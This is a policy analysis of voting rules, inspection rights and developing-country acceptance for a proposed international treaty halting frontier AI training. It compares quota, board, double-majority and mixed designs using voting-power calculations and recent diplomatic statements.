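The score alone can mislead because it doesn't show who can block a proposal. The two-leader council and the nine-seat board with a two-thirds rule pass proposals about equally often, but either leader can block any proposal in the council, while blocking one on the board takes four members. The two leaders could do so with the two board members from the group of four.

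Under a simple majority, the leaders can pass anything they agree on, which is the only reason the quota looks flexible at 48%. The other eighteen members hold 44 votes, so they matter only when the leaders disagree. At a 70% quota, the leaders need more votes, but they can get them from three of the four and ignore the fourteen. The leaders need some of the fourteen only at an 85% quota, where very little passes.

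Under a double majority, the four and any eight of the fourteen can pass a proposal even if all the leaders vote against it.

A regime's power to act, the share of possible coalitions that can pass a proposal, would fall as membership grew. Baldwin and Widgren (2003), in *The Draft Constitutional Treaty's Voting Reform Dilemma*, explain that with any threshold above one half, adding members creates more blocking coalitions than winning ones. They calculate that a European Union rule requiring 60% of states and 60% of population has a power to act of 13.1% with 25 members and 8.5% with 27. For a halt regime with one vote per state and a two-thirds rule, the figure would be 5.8% with twenty members and only one or two in a million with 191.

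### What a veto costs the state that holds it

Coleman also distinguished two kinds of power. A member's power to prevent action is the share of winning combinations that would fail if that member changed its vote to no. A member's power to initiate action is the share of losing combinations that would pass if that member changed its vote to yes. Leech points out that the two are equal under a simple majority of all members but can differ greatly under a supermajority. In the quota design, ties make them slightly different even at a simple majority.

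| Quota design | Leader: prevent | Leader: initiate | One of the four: prevent | One of the four: initiate | One of the fourteen: prevent | One of the fourteen: initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 52.0% | 48.1% | 19.3% | 17.9% | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| 70% | 99.99% | 28.6% | 9.4% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| 85% | 100% | 4.2% | 68.0% | 2.9% | 17.9% | 0.8% |

When the threshold rises from 70% to 85%, a leader gains almost no blocking power and loses most of its ability to get anything passed. The extra blocking power goes to the other eighteen members, a small-scale example of what Keynes warned the Americans about.

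A leader could still have a good reason to insist on an 85% threshold. If members voted by coin toss, the leader would almost never be without an ally, but a hostile coalition might isolate it. The other nineteen members would then have 72 votes to the leader's 28, enough to pass a measure at 70% but not at 85%.

### A mixed design

None of these rules distinguishes between tightening the halt and loosening it, although the default outcome of a failed vote matters in opposite ways for the two. A mixed design would use different rules:

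- A tighter limit proposed by the technical staff stands unless both groups reject it, meaning four of the six and eight of the fourteen.
- A looser limit needs both leaders and eight of the fourteen.

If each state votes by coin toss, a tightening stands 86.4% of the time, because both groups reject it 13.6% of the time, the same rate as for the double majority. A loosening passes 9.9% of the time, which is the leaders' 25% chance of approving it multiplied by the fourteen's 39.5% chance.

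Three of the six, or seven of the fourteen, could therefore keep a tighter limit in force. Coleman's measures don't assume, as most discussions of voting power do, that action needs more than half the votes. Leech gives the example of a fire alarm, which any one person can raise, so the group's power to act is close to 100%. But the others can't easily stop a false alarm. Similarly, if the technical staff tightened limits without good reason, a minority could keep those limits in place, to the leaders' disadvantage.

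One gap in the design is that rejecting a tightening looks much like loosening a limit, but the two require different majorities. The treaty should set a deadline for rejecting a tightening, perhaps thirty days. After that, restoring the old limit would count as a loosening and need both leaders' agreement.

The four could also join eight of the fourteen to reject a tightening that both leaders wanted. Requiring at least one leader's vote for a rejection would prevent this and only slightly raise the chance that a tightening stands, to 87.0%.

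The four have no say in loosening the halt, which seems a mistake given how much the halt depends on them. If loosening instead required both leaders and any ten of the other eighteen members, its chance of passing would be 10.2%, almost unchanged. But if all of the four agreed, only six of the fourteen would need to join them, so most of the fourteen could be outvoted on ending the halt. A drafter who wants to protect both groups could require a majority in each.

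### Whether leaders would give up the veto on inspections

Inspections could follow the rule for tightening, so that a challenge inspection goes ahead unless both groups reject it. A suspected leader won't vote at random, so in the table comparing this design with the others, it is assumed to vote against the inspection while everyone else still votes at random.

| Design | Chance that inspectors enter |
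|---|---|
| Quota, simple majority | 23.0% |
| Quota, 70% | 0.003% |
| Quota, 85% | 0 |
| One vote each, simple majority | 32.4% |
| One vote each, two-thirds | 3.2% |
| Nine-seat board, simple majority | 36.3% |
| Nine-seat board, two-thirds | 14.5% |
| Double majority | 7.4% |
| Two leaders by consensus | 0 |
| Mixed design | 80.2% |
| Mixed design, if the suspect can't vote | 92.6% |

At 70%, the leader has no formal veto but has one in practice, because approving an inspection over its objection would take the votes of its rival, all of the four and at least thirteen of the fourteen.

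The best argument for giving up the veto is that the rival gives it up too. Under consensus, Washington can keep inspectors out of an American data centre, but it can't get them into a Chinese one. Scher and colleagues themselves call challenge inspections critical because, without a credible threat of detection, each side may fear the other is cheating. A government that means to comply and distrusts its rival should prefer the mixed design.

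Its military and intelligence services may disagree. Under the November agreement, a state must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision, and officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. A defence ministry with a secret data centre would see this as a serious risk even if nobody there was training a forbidden model. The United States may also think its intelligence agencies can find most Chinese violations without inspectors, and so consider the exchange a poor one.

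The agreement has some protections that would make the loss easier to accept. Inspectors may pass on only information relevant to the agreement. At sensitive declared chip clusters, the technical body can use more automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less physical access. Scher and colleagues worry that such differences might look unfair, and they probably would to a small state that had to give foreign inspectors full access to its university cluster.

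Leaders might accept losing the veto on inspections if these protections were strong. They would find the rule on tighter limits harder to accept, because the hostile coalition that Aarne and Petrie describe could use it to keep tightening the limits on them. One concession would be to let the two leaders jointly cancel a tightening. The chance that a tightening stands would fall from 86.4% to 68.2%, still far higher than under any rule in the first table. Because neither leader could cancel a limit alone, one that either leader considered necessary would survive unless both groups rejected it.

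The concession should not extend to inspections. Otherwise, the two leaders could agree to keep inspectors away from both of them, and the other members could not check why.

### States do not toss coins

These figures, like the Penrose-Banzhaf index, treat each member's vote as an independent coin toss. They are useful for comparing voting rules but are poor forecasts, because allies and trading partners don't vote independently. Leech defends the coin toss as a way to study the rules themselves, since every member has the right to vote either way.

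The European Union's experience shows that the outcome can differ greatly from the calculation. Baldwin and Widgren put the EU's power to act at 7.8% with fifteen members, expected it to fall to 2.1% with 27 under the voting rules agreed at Nice, and predicted "decision-making paralysis". But after the 2004 enlargement, the EU adopted more than 60% of proposed directives within two years, compared with just under half before.

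That success may be somewhat overstated. Haege notes in *Gridlock in EU Council Negotiations* that EU governments hold a formal vote only when they know the proposal will pass, so voting records reveal little about how often a minority blocks one. EU members also bargain over many subjects at once and mostly want the union to work. The United States and China would have less of a habit of cooperating this way, so a halt council's actual record might be closer to its calculated score.

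#### If the leaders always disagree

If rivalry led the United States and China to always vote on opposite sides, the two-leader council and the 85% quota would never pass anything. In the mixed design, a tightening would stand 87.6% of the time, slightly more often than before, and no loosening could pass, which are the safer results for a halt.

#### If the fourteen vote as a bloc

Developing countries have often coordinated their votes in international bodies, and the fourteen might do so here. *Voting power and voting blocs* studies such coordination in a hypothetical 100-member body. In the twenty-member regime, the clearest case is one vote per member with a two-thirds threshold, because the fourteen then have exactly enough votes to pass a measure.

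If a single coin toss decides the bloc's vote, the power to act rises from 5.8% to 50%, and the leaders and the four lose all influence. The result also depends on the bloc's internal voting rule. If the bloc votes yes whenever at least eight of its members are in favour, the regime passes 39.5% of proposals, and eight states effectively decide for twenty. If all fourteen must agree before the bloc votes yes, only one proposal in 16,384 passes. Coleman likewise concluded that blocs can make a body more or less able to act, depending on how restrictive their internal rules are.

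A small state would have a strong reason to join the bloc. According to Leech, a member has to compare its power when voting separately with its power within the bloc multiplied by the bloc's power in the whole body. Voting separately, each of the fourteen is decisive 5.2% of the time. In a bloc that decides by eight votes, each is decisive 20.9% of the time, and the bloc always gets its way. Joining therefore roughly quadruples each state's power, though a state has to vote against its own view whenever it loses inside the bloc.

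One vote each is therefore likely to produce blocs if one group can reach the threshold alone. The votes on Iran at the IAEA suggest that non-leading states don't always vote together, and fourteen states as different as India and Malawi would often disagree. But leading states will judge the rule by what a united bloc could do. Under the double majority, that bloc could still block everything, but it would need four of the six leading states to pass anything.

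### If a third state becomes a leader

One of the four, perhaps France, might reach the frontier after the members have agreed on the votes but before the halt begins. It would then have as much to lose from a training limit as the United States and China do.

| Design | If the text stays the same | If members adjust it |
|---|---|---|
| Quota, 85% | The newcomer keeps 6 votes | It gets 28, and all three leaders have a veto; power to act 5.7% |
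| One vote each | No change | No adjustment needed |
| Nine-seat board, simple majority | The newcomer competes for one of two seats | A tenth seat; power to act 37.7% |
| Double majority | It already votes with the six | No adjustment needed |
| Two leaders by consensus | The newcomer has no vote | A third veto; power to act 12.5% |
| Mixed design, tightening | It already votes with the six | No adjustment needed |
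| Mixed design, loosening | The newcomer has no say | A third veto; power to act 4.9% |

Raising the newcomer to 28 votes makes it easier to reach the quota, even though it adds a third veto, because it increases the total to 122 and reduces everyone else's share. The remaining three of the four would together hold just under 15% of the votes and could no longer block. Baldwin and Widgren describe the same effect in the EU, where decisions are easier when a few large states hold most of the weight. At a simple majority, the two original leaders would also lose the ability to pass anything by themselves.

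If changing the quotas needs 85% of the votes, as at the IMF, either existing leader can block the adjustment and keep the newcomer at 6. Under the November agreement's consensus rule, either the United States or China could keep France off the council.

A tenth seat on the board would end the fourteen's majority. Their five seats were a majority of nine but would be only half of ten, and a tied vote fails. To keep their majority, they would also need to demand a sixth seat for themselves, which would give them six of eleven.

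In the mixed design, the chance of a loosening depends heavily on how the treaty words the consent requirement. If every leading state must consent, adding a third leader halves the chance, from 9.9% to 4.9%. If the treaty requires the consent of "two leading states", any two of the three are enough, and adding the third leader doubles the chance to 19.8%. A drafter writing for two leaders might not notice the difference, because the two wordings then have the same effect. Requiring every leader's consent is safer for a halt, provided the treaty uses a fixed past date to decide which states count as leaders.

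## Checking whether non-leading states would accept the rules

A drafter can calculate voting power before a treaty exists, but predicting which governments would join is harder. The most direct evidence is what they ask for. Bangladesh's foreign minister, who chaired the UN General Assembly debate in September 2026, counted 128 delegations that raised AI, up from five in 2022, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026).

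### Votes, access and freedom to build

*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) summarises statements by eleven governments outside China and the Western AI powers. None of the summaries mentions a voting rule. The governments asked for several things, and a halt regime could satisfy some of them without giving anyone a vote.

| Demand | Who raised it | What a halt regime could offer |
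|---|---|---|
| A say in the rules | Barbados, South Africa, DR Congo | Votes, or a part in drafting the treaty |
| Access, skills and money | Bangladesh, DR Congo, South Korea | Permitted AI, training for national experts, a fund |
| Freedom to develop AI | India, Nigeria, Argentina | Freedom below the training limit, and little above it |

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape". That is a weaker demand than one vote per state, and a long drafting conference open to all governments might meet it. Bangladesh's prime minister asked for technology transfer, skills and affordable access, all of which a regime could provide without giving Bangladesh a council seat.

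DR Congo asked for both help with AI and a say in setting standards. Its prime minister backed a proposed fund for building up countries' AI capacity. Its foreign minister told the Security Council that developing countries must not be "mere users" of technology designed elsewhere, or mere recipients of standards they had little part in writing. The two demands are connected, because a state without a vote can't stop others from later cutting its access. Donors to the Global Environment Facility showed how easily those who supply a benefit can attach conditions to it.

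South Africa and DR Congo also linked AI to their minerals, including cobalt. They were in effect claiming to be suppliers, and the IAEA once accepted a similar claim when it reserved seats for uranium producers. But a halt would weaken the two countries' position somewhat, because it would reduce demand for new AI hardware.

#### Pakistan's condition

Pakistan came closest to stating terms for a halt. Its foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that his government took seriously the calls to pace frontier AI, but that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He meant that a few countries or companies shouldn't use a slowdown to control access to the technology. Pakistan's defence minister had raised the same worry a year earlier, before slowing AI became a prominent proposal, when he warned the Council against a "technological monopoly" (The Express Tribune,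 *Pakistan pushes for UN oversight of AI*, 2025).

Pacing is milder than halting, so Dar's statement doesn't show that Pakistan would sign either MIRI-linked draft. But it suggests that Pakistan would find the November agreement harder to accept than the September treaty. The November agreement requires American and Chinese inspectors to approve larger training runs, which is fairly literal gatekeeping, whereas the September treaty has governments report such runs to an international agency. The two drafts have similar technical limits, so Pakistan would mostly object to who applies them.

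#### Governments that dispute the danger

Better voting rules would do less to persuade some other governments. India's foreign minister defended each nation's right to develop its own models. Nigeria's vice president, delivering the president's statement, refused to surrender the country's technological future "to paranoia". President Javier Milei of Argentina promised not to regulate AI pre-emptively. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated has little reason to accept a halt, however many votes it gets. The United States, a leading state, poses the same problem, since President Trump dismissed AI risks as a "hoax".

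Finland and Norway launched an appeal that week that was more supportive of outside control. It called for testing before release and independent evaluation, and it urged governments to explore an international institution. According to the Norwegian government, 22 leaders backed it at the launch. Their governments are probably the easiest to recruit for a halt regime, although the appeal calls for control of frontier models and doesn't mention a halt.

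### An alternative forum in Shanghai

Speeches are easy to make, so the organizations governments join may reveal more about them. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). WAICO will be based in Shanghai. 千龙网's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) lists eight more signatories at the end of July, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania. By November, WAICO had 38 founding members, about a fifth of the number of UN member states.

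*World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that the organization's founders include Russia, Brazil, Serbia, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones. *Waico*, a commentary in The Business Times, points out that no G7 or EU country was among the first 29. That leaves out the Netherlands and Japan, which make much of the equipment used to produce advanced chips.

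The official Chinese announcements about the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) describe its purposes and membership but not how members vote. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian business site Клерк.ру, reports that Russia's foreign ministry has published the agreement, but the article's summary also omits the voting rule. A drafter should check the agreement itself before citing WAICO as evidence that non-leading states insist on equal votes or will accept unequal ones.

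President Xi Jinping presented the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization as an answer to the Global South, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the same conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists the organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. These functions mostly answer the demand for access. None of them requires members to stop training models or admit inspectors, so signing is weak evidence that a government would accept a halt.

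#### How much of a rival it could be

If WAICO's 38 members voted together in a halt assembly of 193 states, they would be 27 votes short of blocking a two-thirds decision. At an 85% threshold, the first 29 signatories alone would be just enough to block a decision. But Brazil, Iran and Vietnam have little reason to vote alike on inspections, and WAICO membership doesn't oblige them to.

A state can join WAICO and still support the UN's work on AI. In November a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution supporting the UN's AI panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). Russia had accepted the WAICO agreement the same month.

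An older precedent for this kind of double membership dates from 1964, when developing countries that disliked the postwar trade system gained a second forum, the UN Conference on Trade and Development. Forethought describes it as an alternative to the existing trade agreement and the first organisation to vote in formal political blocs. But some developing countries continued to support weighted votes in development banks and commodity agreements. Governments seem able to object to a voting rule in one body and accept it in another that gives them something they want.

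WAICO would mainly be a threat to a halt that China had not joined. Countries that disliked the halt could then turn to an existing organisation led by a state with frontier developers. If China joined the halt, it would have to apply the regime's chip restrictions to WAICO members too, and WAICO could become a useful channel for distributing permitted AI.

Even in that case, WAICO could affect how states vote. The Business Times commentary argues that WAICO can shape how the world uses AI even without formal authority. A country whose hospitals and ministries relied on Chinese systems might hesitate to support an inspection in China. An equal vote wouldn't remove that dependence, although a secret ballot would help the country vote freely.

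The members are also less committed than their signatures suggest. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). A foreign ministry spokesman said China was the first to do so, according to 第一财经's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). So no signatory ratified in the first sixteen weeks after the signing ceremony. Russia accepted the agreement by government decree later that month. A halt treaty would require much more of its members than WAICO does, so a drafter should expect a longer gap between signing and ratification.

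### What makes an international body acceptable

Governments have accepted every common type of voting rule. After the Second World War, about 45% of intergovernmental organisations used majority voting, 35% required unanimity and 20% weighted their votes, according to Forethought. The political scientists Blake and Payton studied around 300 organisations founded between 1944 and 2005 and found that security organisations were more likely than others to require unanimity.

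A halt regime is at least partly a security organisation, so many foreign ministries would probably expect a veto. The IAEA and the Chemical Weapons Convention show that they don't always insist on one. But both came with civilian benefits or wide agreement that the weapons were dangerous, and the September speeches suggest that governments don't yet agree about AI.

#### What practitioners value

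Some evidence also comes from a survey of people who work at international organisations, who were asked how legitimate an organisation seemed and how well it solved problems. Forethought summarises the survey, which is apparently by Panke, Polat and Hohlstein (2022).

| Feature of the organisation | Perceived legitimacy | Perceived problem-solving |
|---|---|---|
| Regional instead of global membership | Higher | Higher |
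| Access for groups other than states | Higher | No effect listed |
| Diplomacy based on deliberation | Higher | Higher |
| A secretariat with autonomy | No effect listed | Higher |
| Consensus decisions | No effect listed | Lower |

Deliberation here means diplomats exchange reasons and try to persuade one another. It appears in both columns, and a halt regime could adopt it with very little difficulty. For example, the rules could require a council to publish its reasons for a new training limit and answer written objections before making the limit permanent. The regime can't copy the regional membership, because developers could move to any region left out.

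The result for consensus casts some doubt on the November agreement, which relies on consensus throughout. A consensus rule might still attract states that would refuse to join without a veto. The survey measures how people judge existing organisations, not what persuades a government to sign.

These findings deserve limited weight. Forethought does not report the sample size or effect sizes, and its note relies partly on conversations with language models. The respondents also worked inside the organisations, and people who make a career in an institution are likely to think better of it than a government that has refused to join does.

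#### Citizens and governments

Surveys of the general public can show which voting rule citizens think is fair, but governments decide whether to join, and they also consider trade, aid, alliances and pressure from powerful states. Suppose 70% of people in Malawi preferred equal votes. Their government might still accept a council with weighted votes in return for a hospital AI programme, or refuse one with equal votes because a major lender objected.

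How much public opinion matters also depends on who ratifies. In Russia, a decree signed by the prime minister was enough for WAICO. In the United States, 34 senators could block the Law of the Sea Convention whatever most voters thought. The Dutch parliament, if it were deciding whether to restrict ASML, would probably pay more attention to the public, especially ASML's workers.

In Blake and Payton's dataset, how democratic the founding members were made no significant difference to which voting rule an organisation adopted. This is a further hint that public preferences have little to do with the choice of rule, since some difference would be likely if voters had strong views about voting rules and governments followed them. Public opinion could still matter later, when a government has to enforce an unpopular limit for twenty years.

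#### A more direct test

A drafter could learn more by showing governments complete alternative treaties. Four would be enough to start with. All would have the same training limits and inspections, but they would differ in whether votes were equal or weighted and in whether access to permitted AI was guaranteed or left to the leading states.

Governments will exaggerate their demands in any negotiation, so it would be better to ask them to choose between versions of the rules than to rate each one. The drafter could offer them a choice between guaranteed access with weighted votes and discretionary access with equal votes. If Bangladesh preferred the first, access would matter more to it than voting weight, and if Barbados preferred the second, the drafter would know that the two can't be traded at the same rate for every state. Private answers would help too, because a foreign minister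 may have trouble admitting in public that cheaper chips would be enough.

### Voice without votes

Many states would have no council seat for most of the halt, and one vote in a large assembly would rarely change the result. Other rights could give them influence in the cases that affect them most, such as an accusation that one of their laboratories has broken the rules.

Arms-control treaties have a mixed record on such rights. A short, unreviewed project from a 2026 hackathon coded 128 agreements for the authority to inspect, the burden of reporting and compliance, and the ability to challenge a finding. Inspection authority and burden rose almost together, while rights to challenge lagged behind both. Agreements between two parties combined strong inspection powers with heavy obligations, while wider treaties gave members more room for consultation but weaker powers to inspect.

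The coding records whether a right appears in a treaty, but not who bears the burden in practice. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty looks fairly mild by this measure, yet it requires comprehensive inspections only of states without nuclear weapons. India rejected that treaty as discriminatory and built a bomb. So the project is best read as a warning about what drafters tend to leave out, and the November agreement fits that pattern quite well. It gives the two leading states extensive powers to monitor everyone, while other members can only complain to a council on which those two states sit.

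#### Challenging a finding

Suppose monitors at a university in Malawi record a pattern of electricity use that suggests an illegal training run. The university says it was running a weather model. If Malawi had a proper right to challenge the finding, it could see the readings and submit its own computer logs. Analysts from states with no stake in the case would then check the finding, within perhaps fourteen days. Extra monitoring would continue during the review, so a guilty state would gain little by challenging the finding.

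A leading state would have the same right to challenge findings, and more lawyers to help it do so. The treaty would therefore need a fixed deadline and a limit of one appeal per finding. It should also prevent a challenge from delaying the inspectors' entry, since evidence might disappear during the analysts' review.

#### Sitting in on debates

Under the November agreement, states outside the council can attend its discussions only by invitation, and either leading state could block an invitation to a government it was in dispute with. Outside states would benefit more from a right to attend whenever the council discussed a limit or penalty that affected them.

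Inspections need an exception, because a state that sat in on a debate about inspecting its own territory could warn the site. The state should receive the full record after inspectors arrive and be able to reply before the council decides whether a violation occurred.

#### Staffing the secretariat

Hiring nationals of non-leading states would make the institution less dependent on technical staff from American and Chinese laboratories. The treaty could cap the share of senior posts held by any one country's nationals and pay for training where few people have the necessary skills. If the practitioner survey is right that autonomous secretariats solve problems better, staff should also have long contracts and be forbidden to take instructions from their governments.

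Treating these jobs as a form of representation creates a conflict, though, because an inspector from Malawi who followed Malawi's instructions would no longer be impartial. Her government gains some confidence that the staff understand conditions in poorer countries, but she doesn't act as its delegate.

#### Seeing the evidence

The other rights are weak without access to the evidence, because a government can't challenge a finding it hasn't read, or judge whether a lower limit is necessary if only two intelligence services have the data. The September treaty is the better model here because it gives every member evidence of a violation.

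Some secrecy is justified. Inspection files may reveal commercial designs, and a file describing a more efficient way to train AI could help someone break the limits. Many governments would also lack the experts to interpret raw data. A group of states could choose and share a team of cleared analysts, paid from the common budget. The team would see the complete file and report its conclusions without the dangerous details. Malawi would then depend on analysts it had helped choose, which seems much better than depending on Washington or Beijing.

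### Whether protection is enough

Some defenders of a small council would object that if superintelligence could kill everyone, the main benefit of a halt is survival, which people in Malawi would share whether or not Malawi had a vote. A government that believed this should prefer a halt run by two states to a fair institution that arrived too late.

The argument gives states a strong reason to want a halt but a much weaker reason to join one, because a halt would also protect states that stay out. Suppose, for illustration, that a complete halt would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 2%. If Malawi's absence would raise the remaining risk from 2% to 2.01%, Malawi would get nearly all of the protection without joining. If the Netherlands' absence would raise it to 6%, Dutch membership would lower the risk by four percentage points for the Netherlands and everyone else.

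The Netherlands therefore has more reason than Malawi to join for protection, although it would also have to give up more. Malawi's membership still matters in combination with others. If a hundred similar states stayed out and their effects simply added up, the risk would rise by one percentage point. To join, these states would need a benefit that only members get, such as access to permitted AI.

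Protection also lasts only as long as the halt, and under the November agreement the two leading states could end the halt by themselves. A government that fully accepted the danger would have the most reason to demand a say in lifting the halt, because its safety would depend partly on that decision.

Governments have reason to distrust a token seat that lets them speak but gives them no power, particularly if leading states then cite their presence as proof of consent. But a vote can also be token, as it was at the Global Environment Facility when developing countries were afraid to use theirs.

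A better test is whether a state can use a right to change what happens without a leading state's permission. The right to request an inspection passes if the inspection goes ahead by default, and so does the right to send a disputed finding to independent analysts. An invitation to observe fails, as does a right to complain if either leading state can veto the complaint.

### Signs that acceptance is failing

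Governments that stop accepting an institution rarely say so. They are more likely to delay, and each kind of delay can have an innocent explanation. The thresholds in the last column are judgements that a drafter should adjust to suit the institution's members.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | When it becomes worrying |
|---|---|---|
| States sign but don't ratify | Slow parliaments | After two years, important suppliers are still missing |
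| Members pay late | A budget crisis, or a legislature that hasn't approved the money | Several members that can afford to pay stop after losing the same vote |
| A group abstains together | Too little evidence, or too few experts to judge it | The same group abstains on inspections in several unrelated countries |
| States form or join a rival body | They want a benefit the halt regime doesn't provide | The rival supplies chips or approves training that the regime forbids |
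| States don't approve any inspectors | A shortage of staff to check the names | The delay begins only after someone requests an inspection |
| Nobody requests inspections | Nobody suspects a violation | Governments make accusations in public but never through the regime |

The treaty could require the secretariat to publish these figures every year, with separate figures for leading states, suppliers and other members. A single total could be badly misleading. If 188 of 191 states had ratified, the ratification rate would be 98% even if the missing three were the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

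If a third of a halt council abstained on every inspection, about the share of the IAEA's Board that abstained on Iran in June 2025, the council could keep approving inspections for years while those members avoided responsibility for the results. It would be sensible to ask them privately for their reasons after the second or third vote, before they had an alternative organisation to join. WAICO, for example, went from a Chinese proposal to a signed agreement in less than a year, shorter than the notice period for leaving either draft treaty.
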